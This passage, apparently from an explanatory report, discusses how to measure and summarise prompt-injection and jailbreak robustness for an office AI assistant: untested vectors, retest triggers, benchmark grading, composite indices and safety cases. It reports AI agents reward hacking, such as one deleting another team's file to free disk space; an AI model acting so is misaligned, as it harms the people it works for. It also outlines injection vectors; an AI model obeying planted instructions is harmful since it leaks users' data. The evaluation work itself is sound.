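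Catalogues also have gaps. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) reports that the working group revising OWASP's list of the ten main risks considered 20 candidates: the ten existing entries, four narrower risks that it folded into them, and six new ones that it is tracking but has kept off the published list. A company that checked only the published ten would miss those six. A general catalogue also doesn't list the inputs that the company's own assistant reads.

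A "not tested" entry matters because readers tend to read a blank as zero. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 notes that the public contest for that model was still being set up. Its card for Sonnet 5 explains that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 missed the June contest because of the US export order.

Leaving out attacks can also distort a ranking. In the second competition, three models that couldn't process images skipped the computer-use scenarios, where Gemini 2.5 Pro had its worst result, 16.2%. Opus 4.8 tied for first place in the June contest, which had no browser category, but attackers in Anthropic's browser tests succeeded in 31.5% of attempts against the same model without safeguards. The attackers also differed, so the vector may not explain the whole gap, but the contest result didn't indicate that browser attacks would succeed so often.

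If the company can't test a vector in time, it can include a reserve, which is an estimated success rate for that vector. Suppose the check reveals that the office assistant also reads calendar invitations, which anyone can send. With a reserve *r*, the union becomes

1 − (1 − r) × (0.995 × 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.92)

| Assumption about invitations | Reserve | Chance of any success |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0% | 11.2% |
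| As hard to attack as email | 0.5% | 11.6% |
| As hard as web pages | 2% | 13.0% |
| As easy as the connector | 8% | 18.3% |

If the company accepts at most 15%, the decision depends on the reserve *r*, so the testers should try invitations before anyone debates its value. If it accepts up to 20%, all four rows lead to the same decision and the test can wait.

### Is a reserve just guesswork?

The reserve is an invented number in a formula with measured ones, and an evaluator might object that anyone who wants a particular answer can choose the reserve to get it. However, leaving invitations out of the union formula also gives them an unmeasured success rate, which is zero, and the company has no evidence for that rate. Invitations carry text from strangers to a language model, as the four tested vectors do, and attackers succeeded on all four.

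This is a good reason to include a reserve, but the worry about manipulation remains. The company can reduce that risk by choosing *r* before the other results come in, writing down the basis for it, and reporting the union with and without the reserve. If two products have the same untested vector, using the same *r* for both can't change which one ranks higher, because it multiplies both products' chances of resisting every attack by 1 − r.

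An allowance is harder to justify for vectors that nobody has thought of. The company's past reviews may help justify one. If a new vector turned up in each of the last three, the company should expect another in the next. Without such a record, it is more honest to warn in writing that unknown vectors may exist than to assign them a percentage.

### When results expire

An attack success rate describes one system and one set of attackers on a particular date. Low rates usually go out of date sooner than high ones, because a new attack can raise a low rate suddenly, while a high rate falls only when somebody improves the system or attackers fall behind. The attacks in the benchmark from the spring 2025 challenge could defeat most models within 100 attempts when they were new, but by June 2026 the benchmark could no longer distinguish the best models from one another.

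Besides setting a fixed retest date, the company should agree in advance which events will trigger a new test, since the model or the attackers may change the day after the last one.

| Event | What to retest |
|---|---|
| New model version, system prompt or safeguard | Every vector |
| New tool, permission or data source | The new vector, and the ways data can leave |
| Published attack that works on a similar system | Every vector on which it could be used |
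| Much stronger model available to attackers | The vectors with the lowest rates, with that model as the attacker |
| Successful real attack, or a jump in hostile traffic | The affected vector, then the same method on the others |
| Three months without any of these | The vector with the largest expected loss |

The choice of three months is a judgment, but it matches the schedule of the quarterly competitions that Dziemian and colleagues plan, each with new scenarios and current models.

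Replaying saved attacks is an easy way to check whether an update has reopened an old weakness. It doesn't show whether attackers have improved, so some retests need an attacker that adapts. Such attackers are hard to obtain because, according to Kurakin and colleagues, most researchers don't release theirs for fear of misuse. The only public one they could run succeeded in 2 of 80 scenarios against an older Gemini model with its defences on. Their own succeeded in 6, using a freely downloadable model as the attacker and at most 25 queries per scenario. A company that hires outside testers should therefore make sure it can still run their attacker after the contract ends.

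## Writing up the judgment

The company now has to turn the success rates, costs and expected losses for the office assistant into a page that a manager can act on. Organisations that publish safety results for AI models have the same problem on a larger scale. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, gives a grade. Gray Swan lists separate rates, and the testing company Artificial Analysis combines five evaluations into an index.

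### How AILuminate turns answers into grades

AILuminate is MLCommons' family of safety benchmarks. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, describe a draft version that tests resistance to jailbreaks. It works in three steps:

1. Testers send a system 1,200 prompts covering 12 kinds of hazard, such as violent crime and self-harm. A language model judges whether each answer is safe.
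2. They rewrite every prompt with every jailbreak tactic on their list, and the same model judges the new answers.
3. They divide the system's share of unsafe answers by that of a reference system, an open model with good general performance. The ratio determines the grade.

| Grade | Share of unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1%, whatever the reference system's share |
| Very Good | Up to half the reference system's share |
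| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference |
| Poor | 3 times the reference or more |

Across 39 text systems, an average of 79.9% of answers were safe without jailbreaks and 60.1% with them. Under attack, 35 systems got a lower grade, and none graded above Good. The benchmark therefore has a fairly narrow scope. It measures how much worse an open model's answers get when users try widely known jailbreaks.

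A grade alone doesn't show how many answers were unsafe. If 20% of the reference system's answers were unsafe, "Good" would cover anything between 10% and 30%. If MLCommons later switched to a reference system with 8% unsafe answers, a system with 15% would drop from "Good" to "Fair" without having changed. Relative grades suit a buyer comparing products on sale today, but not a company tracking one product over several years.

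MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* names the fall in safe answers, which it calls the resilience gap, as the benchmark's key metric. The gap can be misleading because a system that is already unsafe has fewer safe answers to lose. For sexual content, the safe share fell by 6.4 points, the smallest fall of any hazard, but ended at 52.9%, the lowest share. Hate had the largest fall, 25.7 points, and still ended at 63.2%, among the highest. Goel and colleagues suggest that companies set a maximum gap for each hazard before release. With a maximum of 10 points, sexual content would be the only one of the 12 hazards to pass on these averages.

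The grade also gives every tactic equal weight, and Goel and colleagues acknowledge that weak tactics dampen the effect of strong ones. They don't offer the grade as an assessment of risk, since an attacker needs only one success. Their records show which tactics worked on which prompts, so they could also calculate the worst case for each goal.

The judge is a more serious problem. On a test set of 921 items, it passed 17.1% of unsafe answers and flagged 29.7% of safe ones. A judge with those error rates would flag at least 29.7% of any large set of answers, but it flagged only 20.1% of the answers to undisguised prompts. It must have made fewer errors there than on the test set, whose prompts the developers had rewritten with the jailbreak tactics. Some of the 19.8-point fall may therefore come from the judge making more mistakes on attacked answers. Goel and colleagues say the judge is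 not accurate enough for a full release. They rely on the broad grades to absorb the noise, which can work for random errors but not for a bias that affects all the attacked answers.

The benchmark also mostly leaves out long conversations. Cisco, which sells AI security products, compared single-message attacks with attacks over several messages on 15 models. With several messages, the success rate rose from 2.7% to 24.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 18.1% to 73.4% for Gemini 3 Pro, but fell by 34.7 points for Amazon's Nova Lite. Because the rate can move in either direction, nobody can convert a single-message score into one for conversations.

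A reader can recover AILuminate's averages for each hazard, but not the results for a named product. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* withholds the systems' names, and Goel and colleagues withhold the tactics.

### Separate rates and a single index

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which opened on December 1, 2026, does name the models. It has 17 benchmarks, and its front page gives no overall score. Three of the rates for two recent models are as follows:

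| Benchmark | What the rate counts | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical misuse safeguards | Chance that a jailbreak works within one attempt | 1.4% | 5.7% |
| Biological misuse safeguards | The same | 2.9% | 6.2% |
| Reward hacking | Share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios | 0.8% | 8.0% |

Reward hacking has no attacker. The agent has an ordinary task and takes a shortcut that defeats the task's purpose. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to free up disk space and deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using. This is a real risk for a company that deploys agents, but averaging its rate with the jailbreak rates would give a number with no clear meaning.

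An average would also hide that the models rank differently on cheating and prompt injection. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places on cheating, while Google's newest models were among the strongest against prompt injection. The office assistant's company should start with the prompt-injection results, even though the cheating rates made the headlines.

Even within one benchmark, a model's mean rate over 25 scenarios can be low when its rate in one of them is high. GPT-6.2 Astra's mean was 0.8%, so its rate was at most about 20% in any scenario. Claude Opus 5.5's mean was 4.1%, so it could have cheated every time in one scenario and almost never in the rest. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences in rank mean little.

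Readers can check for bad scenarios to some extent because Gray Swan publishes its data by model and environment, but it keeps the test items private. Faisal also reports that the company funds its public tests itself but sells private evaluations to AI developers, which gives it some reason not to offend them.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index covering harms that almost everyone condemns, such as help with weapons of mass destruction. A model that refused everything would look perfectly safe if the index counted only refusals, so it combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers, and gives refusals more weight.

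If refusals counted twice as much as answers, a model that refused 95% of harmful requests and answered 80% of harmless ones would score 90. So would a model with 90% on both, though it would let through twice as many harmful requests. Artificial Analysis charts the refusal rate separately, so readers can tell such models apart.

For its index, Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through the developers' own services, with whatever filters those include, but runs open models locally without safety classifiers. This comparison is fair for judging what a determined attacker could get from each model, but less fair for a company that would put its own filters around an open model. The index also omits data privacy and leaves malicious tool calls for a later version, so it offers little help in assessing an assistant that might email out customer records.

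### What developers disclose by vector

Anthropic's system cards come closest to what a buyer of the office assistant would need. The card for Claude Opus 5 gives results by surface, so a buyer can work out the average, the highest rate or the union. However, Anthropic both sells the model and chose the tests.

OpenAI's published figures are harder to use. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol was 99.99% robust to direct injection and 97.13% robust to indirect injection, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). As attack success rates, these are 0.01% and 2.87%, so indirect attacks worked nearly 300 times as often. But indirect injection includes email, web pages, documents and connectors, and one figure for all of them can't show which is weakest. The number of attempts matters just as much. If 2.87% is the rate for a single attempt, the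 rate after 100 independent attempts could be anywhere from 2.87% to 95%, depending on how unevenly successes are spread across goals.

Google's most informative figures are in the November study of agent swarms by Kurakin and colleagues. They show how the attack success rate against Gemini 4 Argon depends on the attacking model and the number of queries, which few developers report. But the study tested the model without Google's external defences and for only one kind of attack goal, so a buyer can't use the figures to estimate success rates for attacks through email or web pages in the finished product.

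The 16.5% attack success rate against Meta's Muse Spark on Gray Swan's benchmark comes from Anthropic's card for Opus 5. It is useful for comparing models because each faced the same attacks. But it is a competitor's figure, averaged over many scenarios. A buyer would want Meta's own figures for each vector, measured with the safeguards that Meta's customers get.

### How weights and scales reorder a ranking

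People who build country indices, such as rankings of competitiveness or well-being, have studied these problems for decades. The OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre collected the lessons in their *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008). An index maker has to put the components on a common scale, weight them and choose a formula for combining them, and each of these choices can change the ranking.

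Suppose attacks on system A succeed 1% of the time by email and 20% through a connector. For system B, the rates are 4% and 14%.

| Method | A | B | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 10.5 | 9.0 | B |
| Average with email counting three times as much | 5.8 | 6.5 | A |
| Geometric mean (square root of the product) | 4.5 | 7.5 | A |
| Rates rescaled from 0 to 100, then averaged | 30 | 54 | A |
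| The same, after a poor competitor enters the market | 21 | 19 | B |

The weights in an average determine how much improvement on one vector offsets a decline on another. If email counts three times as much as the connector, a one-point improvement on email makes up for a three-point decline on the connector. An index maker who chose that weight because email seemed "more important" may not have meant to accept that trade. Using equal weights is also a choice, since it lets a one-point improvement on any vector offset a one-point decline on any other.

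The last two rows use a common rescaling, in which 0 is a rate of zero and 100 is the worst rate on the market. At first the worst rates are 5% for email and 50% for the connector, so B's 4% for email becomes 80. When a competitor arrives with a 40% rate for email, B's 4% becomes 10, and B overtakes A although neither system has changed.

The handbook advises index makers to recompute the ranking under other reasonable choices and report how much it changes. An honest summary of A and B is that A is better against email attacks and B is better against connector attacks. A buyer who knows which kind of attack matters more can use that summary to choose between them without the index.

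### When the test becomes the target

Once customers look at a score, developers have a reason to improve it by the easiest means. Suppose a benchmark averages 20 jailbreak tactics, of which two succeed on 90% of prompts and the other 18 on 10%. The average is 18%. A developer can halve it to 9% by blocking either the 18 weak tactics or the two strong ones. An attacker who knows the best remaining tactic still succeeds 90% of the time in the first case, but only 10% of the time in the second. If the weak tactics are easier to block, publishing the average encourages developers to block those and leave the strong ones working.

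Developers can also train their systems on the test prompts. To discourage this, MLCommons uses a hidden set of prompts for its official safety grades. It took the prompts for its draft jailbreak benchmark from its practice set, which developers can use, but plans to use hidden prompts for the full version. However, outsiders can't check whether hidden prompts are harmful or resemble what attackers do. An evaluator could partly solve this by publishing each year's prompts after replacing them.

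Hidden prompts don't help if the attackers think of something the testers didn't. Heaton (2026) writes in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* that an outside firm commissioned by Anthropic reported a 0.00% success rate for prompt injection against Claude Code's Auto Mode, and that a researcher using one targeted attack then succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time in a small sample.

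### The case for a single number

The people who approve a product often have ten minutes and no background in security. Peter Mattson, one of AILuminate's developers, told AIwire that he wanted grades to be "something that a nonexpert can actually understand and reason with" (*Shining a Light on AI Risks*, 2024).

A single number also makes it easier to hold developers to account. Developers have usually compared a new model with their own previous one. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out that this shows improvement but not whether the model is secure by a common standard. A public ranking lets a customer or journalist ask why one company's safeguards cost $58 to break when another's cost more than $14,000. Goel and colleagues add that developers gain little commercially from strong defences unless somebody independent measures the difference.

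The combined judgment is also useful in procurement, because a contract needs a condition that both sides can check. It is less useful for tracking trends, because tests change. Opus 5's score on Gray Swan's benchmark more than doubled between July and September, although the model stayed the same. Anyone plotting a trend should rerun the old model on the new test.

These arguments are strongest when the number is used to reject products or decide what to examine next. A model that anyone can break for $58 has a problem however one weights the results. A good score is much weaker grounds for approval, because it may come from how the testers averaged the results, which attacks they chose or which vectors they left out.

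### Profiles, thresholds and safety cases

The simplest alternative is a profile, a table with one row for each vector. A profile still needs a decision rule, or each reader will pick the row that supports what they already wanted. The company should write the rule before the results arrive. For example, the rule could be to switch off any vector through which one attack could expose more than 1,000 records.

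That rule is a minimum threshold, so a good average cannot make up for failing it. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards applies the same idea by listing attacks that a leading model should withstand, all of which other developers already defend against in practice. A model that fails is behind its peers, and passing shows only that a model meets the minimum. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems.

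A threshold should apply to the upper confidence limit of the attack success rate, because a measured rate of 1.8% from 1,000 attempts doesn't show that the true rate is below 2%. Even if no attack succeeds, testers need 149 independent attempts to put the 95% upper limit below 2%. Developers may also stop improving a system once it passes, so a threshold works best alongside a measure that rewards further progress.

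A safety case gives the reasons for a judgment as well as the result. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) follows a British defence standard in defining it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. For misuse, the paper distinguishes inability cases, which are arguments that the model can't do the dangerous thing, from control cases, which are arguments that safeguards will stop it. The office assistant needs a control case because it can read customer records and send email.

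Clymer and colleagues sketch a control case in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025). A developer starts with the broad claim that misuse of the model won't raise the risk of a large-scale harm above some threshold, then breaks it into smaller, testable claims. The example gives the developer a month to notice rising risk and respond before it crosses the threshold. The month is an arbitrary placeholder, and a real developer would have to justify its own figure.

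For the office assistant, the main claim might be that attackers will get fewer than ten customer records a month. It would depend on four smaller claims:

- The company has listed every route by which outsiders' text reaches the assistant.
- At current traffic, about 14 planted instructions a month succeed.
- The allow-list stops data from leaving in 19 of 20 such cases.
- If any of this changes, staff will notice and switch off the affected vector before attackers have taken ten records.

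A reviewer can attack each claim separately. Discovering that the assistant reads calendar invitations would have refuted the first claim, whatever the success rates on the other vectors. But the developer usually writes the argument and selects the evidence, and a long document can persuade a reader who can't find its weakest step. The company should therefore pay somebody else to try to refute the argument. A safety case is also a poor way to rank ten products, because a profile or a score takes far less work.

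### A one-page judgment for the office assistant

The page below combines a profile with thresholds. Like the rest of the example, it uses invented figures, based on 1,000 attempts on each vector.

*Decision.* Staff may use the office assistant with email, shared documents and web pages. The third-party connector and calendar invitations stay switched off.

Under the rule set before testing, expected losses must stay below 10 customer records a month, and no open vector may let one attack expose more than 1,000 records.

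*Scope.* This judgment covers theft of customer records through planted instructions, for the current model version and safeguards. It doesn't cover misuse by staff or mistakes the assistant makes without an attacker.

*Main vectors.*

| View | As tested | With the connector off and the allow-list on |
|---|---|---|
| Highest success rate for one injection attempt | Connector, 8% | Web pages, 2% |
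| Lowest cost to the attacker per leak | Email, $4 | Email, $40 |
| Most leaks per month | Email, 5 | Email, 0.5 |
| Largest expected loss per month | Connector, 400 records | Email, 0.5 records |
| Chance of a leak after one attempt on each open vector | 5.6% | 0.17% |
| Total expected loss per month | 407 records | 0.7 records |

*Uncertainty.* If an attacker tries each of the three open vectors once, the chance that at least one injection succeeds is 3.5%, give or take 1.1 points for sampling error. The expected loss would still meet the rule if the allow-list failed completely (7 records a month), but not if attackers moved all their current spending to email (about 31 records a month).

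*Not tested.* Calendar invitations, and attackers who make many attempts and learn from their failures. There may also be vectors that nobody has listed.

*Conditions.* Before launch, testers must confirm that, with the allow-list on, no more than 5% of successful injections cause a data leak. The security team must stop the assistant from reading outside email if hostile messages exceed 20,000 a month, ten times the current number. The company must limit how many records one request can retrieve and repeat the tests before restoring the connector.

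The judgment expires on March 5, 2027, or immediately if the company changes the model, gives the assistant a new tool, or learns of an attack that works on a similar assistant. The head of security is responsible for the retest and can switch the assistant off.

If the manager wants one number to pass on, 0.7 records a month is the best choice, as long as the words "with the connector off and the allow-list on" are included. Without those two protections, the figure is nearly 600 times as high.

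### Questions to ask about a single-number claim

- What does the percentage count: attempts, goals, runs or answers? "97% robust" and "3% of attacks succeed" may describe the same result, or may count quite different things.
- How many attempts did the attackers have, and did they know how the defences worked?
- Which vectors does the number cover, and does your product have others?
- What was the worst result on any vector or scenario? If the publisher won't give it, multiply the average by the number of equally weighted parts to get an upper limit.
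- Does the ranking change with different weights, or when somebody adds or removes a competitor?
- How often was the judge wrong on answers like these?
- Will you get the same safeguards and settings as the testers had?
- Who chose and paid for the test, and could the developer have trained on it?
- When did the test take place, and what would make the publisher withdraw the result?
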